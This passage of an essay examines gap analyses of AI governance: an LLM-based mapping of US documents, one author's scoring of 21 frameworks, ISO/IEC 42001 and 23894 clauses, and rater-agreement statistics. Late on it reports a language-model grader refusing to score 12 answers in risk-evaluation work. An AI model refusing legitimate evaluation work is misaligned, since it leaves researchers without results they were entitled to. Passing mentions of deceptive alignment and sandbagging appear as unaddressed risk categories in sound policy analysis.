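The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that most of its documents are in English and come from the US government, mainly at the federal level, and that many are proposals. A bill that never passes can count as much in the totals as a law in force. The team warns that the patterns do not represent AI governance around the world.

AGORA's scope includes standards, but most of its documents come from the US government, so formal standards can make up only a small share of the collection. Paywalls may be part of the reason. The rankings are therefore evidence about what US lawmakers and agencies write about, and they would look much the same if the archive contained no ISO or IEC standards.

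The result for "governance failure", one of the most covered subdomains, is unreliable. The team found that the model did not interpret the term accurately enough, and advises against using the subdomain's high rank. In the taxonomy, the term refers to the risk that rules and institutions cannot keep up with AI. Nearly every document in the archive sets up rules or institutions, so a model that confuses governance with governance failure would find the subject in nearly all of them.

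More generally, the model tended to score documents as covering a risk when they contained language about governance. This could inflate the scores of texts that gap analysts worry about, such as a framework that discusses oversight and accountability at length without mentioning any particular danger. The bias probably affects some subdomains more than others, so lowering every score by the same amount would not correct the ranking. A systematic validation study was still under way when the team described the current results, and the team was using spot checks to find errors in the meantime.

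The project's interactive charts partly make up for these limits. Readers can separate enacted laws from proposals, count only documents with good coverage, or search for a single document and see how the model rated it. One suggested view shows enacted documents that mention a compute threshold, a level of training compute that lawmakers often use to identify the most advanced models. For grave risks, that view is probably more informative than the overall ranking.

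### One person's scores for 21 texts

The third study, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), is a post of 15 April 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Franklin scored 21 "governance instruments" against 29 risk subcategories in eight categories. The instruments include the EU AI Act, the NIST AI RMF, the Bletchley Declaration and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Franklin chose them for their prominence, their relevance to frontier AI and their spread across regions.

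Franklin seems to have done the scoring alone. The post is written in the first person ("I scored") and mentions neither a second rater nor a language model, so it has no measure of agreement between raters. But Franklin published the scores with the reasoning and excerpts behind them, and invited readers to challenge them.

The scale has four levels:

- 0: the document does not mention the risk.
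- 1: it mentions the risk, for example in a preamble, but has no operative provisions.
- 2: it has specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices.
- 3: it has specific provisions, and audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body to back them up.

Franklin scored only what a document mandates, not what it implies, and preferred to give too little credit rather than too much. The MIT team's model tended to give too much. The average score across all 609 combinations of 21 instruments and 29 subcategories was 0.64 out of 3.

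| Risk category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Information and knowledge | 0.62 |
| Operations and infrastructure | 0.48 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 |

### Nearly nine in ten

The post's best-known finding is that nearly nine in ten "policy-risk intersections" contain either silence or non-operative language. This figure refers to the 168 combinations of instrument and broad category (21 × 8), not to the 609 detailed scores. The post's data support it, since 58% of the combinations scored 0 and 30% scored 1, which makes 88%. Another 10% scored 2, and 2% scored 3.

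Alignment and control, the subject closest to loss of control, has the highest average but accounts for only 21 of the 168 combinations. If all 21 instruments had excellent provisions on alignment and control and were silent on everything else, 147 of the 168 combinations, or 87.5%, would still be silent. The nine-in-ten figure is so broad that it would barely change even if every instrument covered alignment fully. Economic and societal subjects weigh heavily in it, and many of the 21 texts never set out to address those.

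The average score for alignment and control is 1.04, which is about the level of a bare mention and far from a solution. A few company policies raise that average. Anthropic's framework scored 2.3, and Franklin reports that Google DeepMind's matched it. The other 19 instruments average about 0.9. The EU AI Act scored 1.3.

A category's average can also hide gaps within it. Franklin lists 11 subcategories with almost no coverage in any of the 21 instruments. One is monitoring for deceptive alignment, where a model behaves as if it shares its developers' goals while having others. Another is protocols for escalating problems with autonomous systems. Both probably belong to the highest-scoring category. If so, most of that category's score must come from more familiar measures, such as safety testing and red-teaming, which Franklin notes AI companies already do.

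### Problems with the scores

Franklin writes that no voluntary framework or company document scored 3 on any subcategory, but the post also gives Anthropic's framework an average of 2.3 on both "alignment and control" and "security and conflict". An average of 2.3 requires at least one score above 2, so either a company document did score 3 on some subcategory or the category scores are not simple averages. The discrepancy matters because a score of 3 is supposed to mark enforcement, and Franklin argues that only law provides any.

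A related problem with the 88% figure is that the post sorts category scores, which include fractions such as 0.3 and 0.5, into whole numbers without explaining how. If Franklin rounded to the nearest number, an instrument that mentions one risk in a category of three would count as not addressing the category. The shares of 58%, 30%, 10% and 2% imply an average of 0.56, while the eight category scores average about 0.63, so the rounding evidently removed some coverage. Coverage would still look thin under a different rule, but the exact figure might change.

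The scale combines how specific a text is with whether anyone enforces it. A voluntary framework with detailed tests for biological weapons would get a 2, while a law with one short but enforceable provision on the subject could get a 3. Franklin says a 3 means only that a policy makes an effort at enforcement, not that the policy is good. The published excerpts are therefore a better guide than the score to whether a document would help a developer find a dangerous capability.

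The scores for individual instruments also depend on where a legal system sets out its detailed requirements. The AI Act scored 0.5 on security and conflict, compared with 2.3 for Anthropic's framework and 2.0 for OpenAI's. Franklin concludes that voluntary commitments outperform the most comprehensive binding law on the risks of frontier AI. That may be true of the Act's wording alone, but the Act leaves the detail of its duties for GPAI models to the Code of Practice, which covers CBRN weapons and cyber offence. Scoring the Act alone therefore understates what is expected of developers under EU rules.

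### The argument about companies

Franklin claims that company frameworks give a misleading impression of coverage. Anthropic's and DeepMind's frameworks scored 2.3 on alignment and security but no more than 0.3 on economic or societal risks. Franklin argues that the companies address risks they have a commercial interest in controlling, since safe products let them keep expanding, and leave out risks they contribute to, such as market concentration and job losses.

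Franklin's explanation has some merit. A company is unlikely to write binding rules against its own market power, and a regulator who read only the company frameworks would get a lopsided picture. But the scores don't establish the motive. These frameworks are policies on severe risks from dangerous capabilities, so a low score on job losses, like ALTAI's poor result as a security guide, measures a document against a purpose it does not have. A better test would be to look for omissions within the frameworks' own subject, such as risks from models that companies use only internally, and see whether those omissions also favour the companies.

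A second claim is that governance follows the capabilities of existing institutions rather than the size of the risks. The scores fit the first half, because well-covered subjects tend to be those for which tests and disclosure rules already exist. They cannot support the second half, because Franklin's matrix does not estimate the size of each risk and treats every subcategory equally, whether it concerns lost skills or human extinction.

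Franklin concludes that another voluntary framework is worth little because mechanisms to monitor, audit and punish are scarce. This seems too general. Franklin calls for a connector between private technical expertise and public accountability, and the EU already has one in harmonised standards, though not yet for GPAI models.

### Which results apply to formal standards

| | Security audit | MIT and CSET mapping | Franklin's matrix |
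|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | NIST AI RMF, ICO toolkit, ALTAI | About 1,000, mostly from the US government | 21 laws, frameworks, declarations and company policies |
| Yardstick | Passages that could weaken security | 24 risk subdomains | 29 risk subcategories |
| Raters | Five auditors, with four specialists checking a subset | A language model | Apparently one person |
| Scale | Probability (1–5) × severity (1–4) | No, minimal or good coverage | 0–3 |
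| Formal standards | None | In scope, but few | None named in the post |

The table has no scores for ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 or ISO/IEC 42001. The closest evidence concerns the NIST AI RMF, which two of the studies include. The RMF is not a formal standard, but it is a general risk management document of the same type, so the auditors' complaints about undefined limits and tolerances probably apply to ISO guidance too. ISO/IEC 23894 likewise leaves each organisation to set its own risk criteria. The inference about ISO guidance rests on the documents' similarity, and readers could check it against the ISO text.

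The MIT rankings and Franklin's averages are about laws, government proposals and company policies. They may help explain the state of formal standards, since standards committees often respond to what governments ask for, but they cannot show whether a given standard has a clause on weapons or loss of control. Neither a low average for "AI governance" nor a high score for Anthropic's framework is evidence of how well ISO/IEC 42001 covers these risks.

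Raters could apply either scoring method to formal standards with little change. They would have to buy the texts, and copyright might prevent them from publishing long excerpts to support their scores. They would also need to decide how to treat certification. Under Franklin's scale, audits can raise a provision from 2 to 3, the top mark. Auditors certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, so it might score 3 for any risk it specifically addressed. ISO/IEC 23894 has no such certification, so it could never score above 2, even if its guidance on the same risk were much better.

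## How the choice of method changes the answer

Franklin's scale cannot give ISO/IEC 23894 the top mark, so the method limits the result before anyone reads the standard. Every gap analysis has limits of this kind, because the analyst must choose which documents and editions to read, which risks to look for, how to divide up the text, what counts as addressing a risk, and who decides.

### Five choices

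The choice of documents can affect the size of the gap an analysis finds. In the Oxford memo, Ziosi and colleagues found that three general standards do not explicitly address incident reporting, but they did not examine ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's table for that standard lists entries titled "External reporting" and "Communication of incidents", so including it would probably have narrowed the gap. Some gap might have remained, because the titles do not show which incidents count or whom a company must tell.

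The choice of edition can affect the result as much as the choice of document. An analyst who looked for deception by AI systems in NIST's generative AI profile would have found it in the April 2024 draft but not in the final version.

Franklin's average of 0.64 out of 3 depends on a list of 29 risk subcategories, many of them economic or social. The two categories closest to the EU Code's four risks averaged 1.04 (alignment and control) and 0.73 (security and conflict). If Franklin had scored only those two, the same 21 texts would have had a higher average, between these two figures.

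The result of any study that counts things depends on the unit it counts. Madhavan and colleagues found 136 security concerns in three documents. When their auditors saw several problems in one phrase, they logged each one separately. The total would have been lower if they had counted faulty phrases instead.

The coverage measured from Franklin's data also depends heavily on what counts as addressing a risk. Of the 168 combinations of document and risk category, 42% scored at least 1, meaning the document at least mentions the risk. Only 12% scored at least 2, which requires specific provisions, and 2% scored 3, which requires provisions backed by enforcement.

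The last choice is who judges coverage. In the MIT mapping, a language model ranked "governance failure" among the most covered risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative disregards this result because the model misunderstood the term. A human who knew the definition would probably have ranked it much lower.

### One invented standard, three results

The test for "addressing" a risk probably matters most, because it can move a result from no coverage to full coverage with no change to the text. Suppose an invented standard for AI developers contains these provisions:

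- The organisation shall identify, assess and treat risks to people from its AI systems.
- The organisation shall record each assessment, and management shall approve it.
- A note: misuse of an AI system can include large-scale cyber-attacks.

An analyst checks this standard against the Code's four risks under three rules. The naming rule gives credit for a risk if the text mentions it. The general-duty rule gives credit if the text requires identifying and treating risks of any kind. The audit rule gives credit only if an auditor could find a failure specific to that risk.

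| Risk | Naming rule | General-duty rule | Audit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN harm | No | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | No | Yes | No |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No |
| **Coverage** | **1 of 4** | **4 of 4** | **0 of 4** |

The audit rule gives no credit even for cyber offence. An auditor can object that a developer has no risk assessment, or that nobody approved the one it has, but those failures would be the same whatever the risk. The note on cyber-attacks only gives an example, so a developer that never considered them has not broken any requirement.

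All three analysts have read the standard correctly. If they published only their totals, a reader might think they had read three different standards.

The rules also give credit for different changes to the standard. If the drafting committee added a note that mentioned pathogens, deception and loss of control, the score under the naming rule would rise to 3 or 4 out of 4, depending on whether deception counts as manipulation, but developers would not have to do anything new. If the committee instead required developers to test whether a model can carry out cyber-attacks, which would do far more for safety, only the audit score would rise, to 1 out of 4.

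Crosswalks come closest to the general-duty rule, because a related provision is enough for a match. Measure 2.6 in the AI RMF calls for evidence that a system is safe and "can fail safely". NIST's table pairs it with ISO/IEC 42001 entries on event logs, monitoring, verification and validation, and risk assessment. Those activities are relevant, but judging by the entries' titles, an organisation could do all of them without checking that its system fails safely.

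### The case for general clauses and the case against

Defenders of general clauses can argue that a duty to manage risk is meant to cover every risk, including those nobody has thought of yet. A list of dangers could be out of date long before the next edition of a standard, because ISO can leave a standard unchanged for years, as it did when it confirmed the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 in 2023. A list can also encourage an organisation to stop looking for risks once it has dealt with the items listed.

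Adams's *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001* reports a similar view among early adopters of the standard, who argue that AI risks are more subjective than other risks but should be treated the same way. Adams works for BSI, which publishes and sells British editions of ISO standards, so the account is not disinterested. Still, companies that already manage financial and safety risks in one system have an obvious reason to want AI risk there too.

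The opposing argument is that a general clause leaves too much to the organisation. A developer could follow every clause, pass its audit and never test whether its model helps people make weapons. The certificate would be genuine, but a customer or regulator would be wrong to treat it as evidence about the model's weapons risk.

Both sides make claims about wording, so it helps to look at the wording that is public.

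### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The free sample of ISO/IEC 42001 in SIST's catalogue includes most of the clauses on planning. Suppose a company with a powerful general-purpose model wants a certificate and would prefer not to run expensive tests. It would go through these steps:

1. **Scope (4.3).** The company sets the boundaries of its management system. It has to consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, but it could try to leave out a research model that it has not released.
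2. **Criteria (6.1.1).** It writes its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks.
3. **Identification (6.1.2).** It identifies risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". The company also sets those objectives, which might be accuracy and reliable service.
4. **Analysis (6.1.2).** For the risks it has identified, it assesses the consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies and, "where applicable", their realistic likelihood.
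5. **Treatment (6.1.3).** It chooses controls, compares them with Annex A and justifies any that it leaves out. Designated managers then accept the remaining risk.
6. **Impact assessment (6.1.4).** It assesses what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through "foreseeable misuse".

The company could get through the first five steps without considering a pathogen. The analysis covers harm to society, but only for risks the company has already identified, and it starts from its own objectives when identifying them. If it never identified weapons as a risk, it would not analyse or treat that risk.

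The impact assessment is harder to avoid, and it is the best evidence for the defenders of general clauses. It does not depend on the company's objectives, and it covers development as well as use. Other developers publicly list biological weapons among the risks of their models, so the company could hardly argue that this misuse was unforeseeable. An auditor who found that the assessment did not mention it would have good grounds to object.

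But the company could answer with a paragraph that calls such misuse unlikely, and none of the planning clauses up to this point specifies a test of whether that is true. An auditor could argue that an untested guess is not valid under clause 6.1.2, which requires that the risk assessment process be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". That argument might succeed, but a lenient auditor might never make it.

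Annex A may help a little, since the corresponding guidance in Annex B includes an entry on verification and validation. But the company could leave that control out if its own risk assessment did not require it.

The wording therefore supports part of each argument. The general clauses cover weapons and probably loss of control, at least through the impact assessment, so it is wrong to say that ISO/IEC 42001 cannot apply to these risks. But a developer could probably conform without testing for a dangerous capability, as the critics claim. The critics have the stronger case when an outsider relies on the certificate, because the outsider cannot tell whether the company worked carefully or did the minimum.

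ISO/IEC 42001 itself makes a modest claim in its introduction, that a conforming organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability".

### Why ISO/IEC 23894 ages better

ISO/IEC 23894 provides more support for the argument that general clauses age well. According to the sample in SIST's catalogue, organisations should set up structures to identify emerging risks, technologies and uses. They should also feed previously unknown risks into their continual improvement, keep up with new research findings, and consider their internal use of AI.

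A developer that had followed this advice in good faith since 2023 would have taken research on sandbagging and agents into account as it appeared, without waiting for ISO to revise anything. By contrast, NIST's 2024 list of twelve generative AI risks leaves out loss of control and will do so until NIST changes it.

ISO/IEC 23894 handles new risks best, but it consists of recommendations. ISO/IEC 42001 refers to it on risk management only in notes, which do not turn its advice into requirements. A company can therefore be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 without following ISO/IEC 23894.

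A drafting committee can combine general duties with named subjects. Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, in the text that SIST reproduces, already names one external issue: "The organization shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue." A similar sentence could require every developer to determine whether its models might have dangerous capabilities. Under the naming rule, this would count as coverage, and an auditor could find a failure if the developer had never considered the question.

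The climate sentence also shows that a clause can pass the audit rule and still require very little, because an organisation can comply by deciding that climate change is not relevant. A gap analysis should therefore ask a fourth question, about what evidence the organisation must have for its answer. An auditor would have something to examine if the clause named a risk and required the organisation to test for it and record the results.

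A committee could name the risks in a separate document that is quicker to revise, and require organisations to check against it. ISO/IEC 23894 is already a step in this direction because it advises organisations to consider AI guidelines and frameworks for their own field, which for a frontier developer would presumably include the Berkeley profile.

### How to measure agreement between raters

Whichever rule a study uses, careful readers sometimes disagree when they apply it. In another invented example, two raters each judge 40 clause-risk pairs.

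| | Rater B: covered | Rater B: not covered |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: covered** | 4 | 4 |
| **Rater A: not covered** | 4 | 28 |

The two raters agree on 4 + 28 = 32 pairs, or 80%. Much of this agreement could be chance, because both choose "not covered" most of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance.

Each rater judged 8 of the 40 pairs, or 20%, to be covered. If both had given out their answers at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "covered" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and on "not covered" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 68%. Kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

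κ = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 ÷ 0.32 = 0.375, or about 0.38.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. These raters' agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

Raw agreement is especially misleading for grave risks, because most clauses do not address them. Suppose a third rater marked all 40 pairs "not covered" without reading the standard. This rater would agree with Rater A on 32 pairs, as many as Rater B did after reading everything, but the kappa between Rater A and the third rater would be 0.

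The problem also can't be seen in the raters' totals. The raters agree on only 4 of the 12 pairs that at least one of them called covered, yet both would report that the standard covers 8 of 40 pairs, or 20%. A reader who saw only the totals would think that each confirmed the other.

Kappa's drawback is that it depends on how common each answer is. If the raters had agreed on 16 covered pairs and 16 uncovered ones, with the same eight disagreements, raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.60. A kappa from a study of privacy, which many documents discuss, is therefore a poor benchmark for a study of loss of control.

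### Real agreement figures, for people and models

In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two people rated 280 papers for relevance with a kappa of 0.31, which the paper calls "fair" agreement. The invented raters' kappa of 0.38 would usually get the same label. Agreement between a person and a chatbot was lower, at 0.17 in one pairing and almost exactly 0 in another.

Language models did much better in *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks. GPT-5.2 first classified passages in company documents by whether they acknowledged any AI risk. Its agreement with individual human coders (kappa) ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, compared with 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of human coders.

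The model then picked the specific risks from MIT's list of 24. The researchers measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of risks both raters chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. Between humans, the average ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, so even people reading the same passage shared only about half to two-thirds of the risks they named. The model and a human scored between 0.51 and 0.76. The invented raters score 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33.

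This is encouraging for using a model to read hundreds of standards, but the task is easier than a gap analysis. A company that writes about the risk of AI-enabled fraud has clearly acknowledged it, whereas a clause on "foreseeable misuse" may or may not address biological weapons, depending on the rule the study uses. Each study should therefore test its model on its own task.

A language model may also refuse to assess some material. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) used two language models to grade other models' answers in tests related to the EU Code. The graders agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, but one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. MIT and CSET used the same model in the pilot of their mapping. A clause in a standard is less likely to trigger a refusal than a chatbot's answer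 about a weapon, but any refusals would probably be concentrated on the gravest risks. A study should therefore report the number of refusals and their subjects.

High agreement between raters does not show that a rule is useful. The naming rule would probably produce the highest kappa of the three, because anyone can search a text for a word. Raters would disagree more often on the audit rule, because they need to know how audits work to apply it, but its results would reveal more about what a certified company has to do.

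Madhavan and colleagues discarded any issue on which the auditors could not unanimously agree, though they kept a record of the disagreement. This makes the final list more reliable, but it may also remove a problem that only the most expert auditor noticed. The description of their method does not make clear whether the agreement figures, which are above 0.8, include the discarded issues. If they don't, the auditors initially agreed less than the figures suggest.

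### Who can check an ISO mapping

Readers can settle some disputes by reading the documents being compared. This is easy for the AI RMF, which NIST publishes for free, but much harder for ISO standards. Standards Australia charges 242.18 Australian dollars for its edition of ISO/IEC 42001. To check all of the Oxford memo's main comparisons, a reader would also need ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51.

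The free samples tend to stop before the parts that matter most to a gap analyst. The longest sample of ISO/IEC 42001 in SIST's catalogue ends in clause 6.1.4, just as it begins to set out what an impact assessment must cover. It therefore leaves out Annex A, which contains the controls that auditors use, and Annex C, whose sources of risk include "Level of automation", according to the contents list from Standards Australia. An analyst checking whether the standard covers loss of control would want to read that entry.

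The sample of ISO/IEC 23894 in SIST's catalogue ends just before the clauses on risk criteria and risk identification, and it omits Annex B, which covers sources of risk. The preview of the British edition, BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2024), stops on the first page of the main text.

Copyright also makes mappings harder to check. The notice in these standards prohibits reproducing any part of them or posting it online without written permission, unless the notice itself or the context of implementation allows it. An analyst can usually quote a few words but would need permission to publish a table with the full wording of every clause. Most readers of a mapping therefore see only clause numbers and the analyst's paraphrase, which may already contain the judgement they want to check.

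Gap analyses consist largely of claims that a standard omits something, and paid access to standards affects these claims most. One short quotation may be enough for readers to judge a claim that a standard covers loss of control, but they need the whole text, including the annexes, to judge a claim that it doesn't.

Committee members, certification firms, large companies and universities with subscriptions are best placed to check gap analyses. Many of them know the standards well, but certification firms earn money from audits, and certified companies have a reason to prefer the general-duty rule. The price of the standards is more likely to deter small campaign groups and independent researchers, who might apply a stricter rule.

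Readers can check clause numbers in any identical edition of a standard, and national editions often reproduce the ISO text unchanged. SIST, for example, does this with the European version of ISO/IEC 42001, which CEN approved on 13 March 2026. The catalogue that carries the samples also offers one-day reading access to some standards. Analysts can make checking easier by quoting the few words on which each judgement depends and listing the parts of the standard that the raters read.

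### What to look for in a gap analysis

A reader who has only a few minutes with a gap analysis should look for:

- the exact edition of each document, and whether it was a draft;
- the list of risks, who wrote it, and whether it existed before the analysis began;
- the rule for "addresses", with at least one borderline case to show how the raters applied it;
- a clause number and a few quoted words for each claim of coverage, and a list of the parts searched for each claim of absence;
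- whether each clause is a requirement, a recommendation or a note;
- the number of raters and their agreement on the grave risks alone, measured before they discussed their differences;
- the direction of the mapping, if the result is a percentage.
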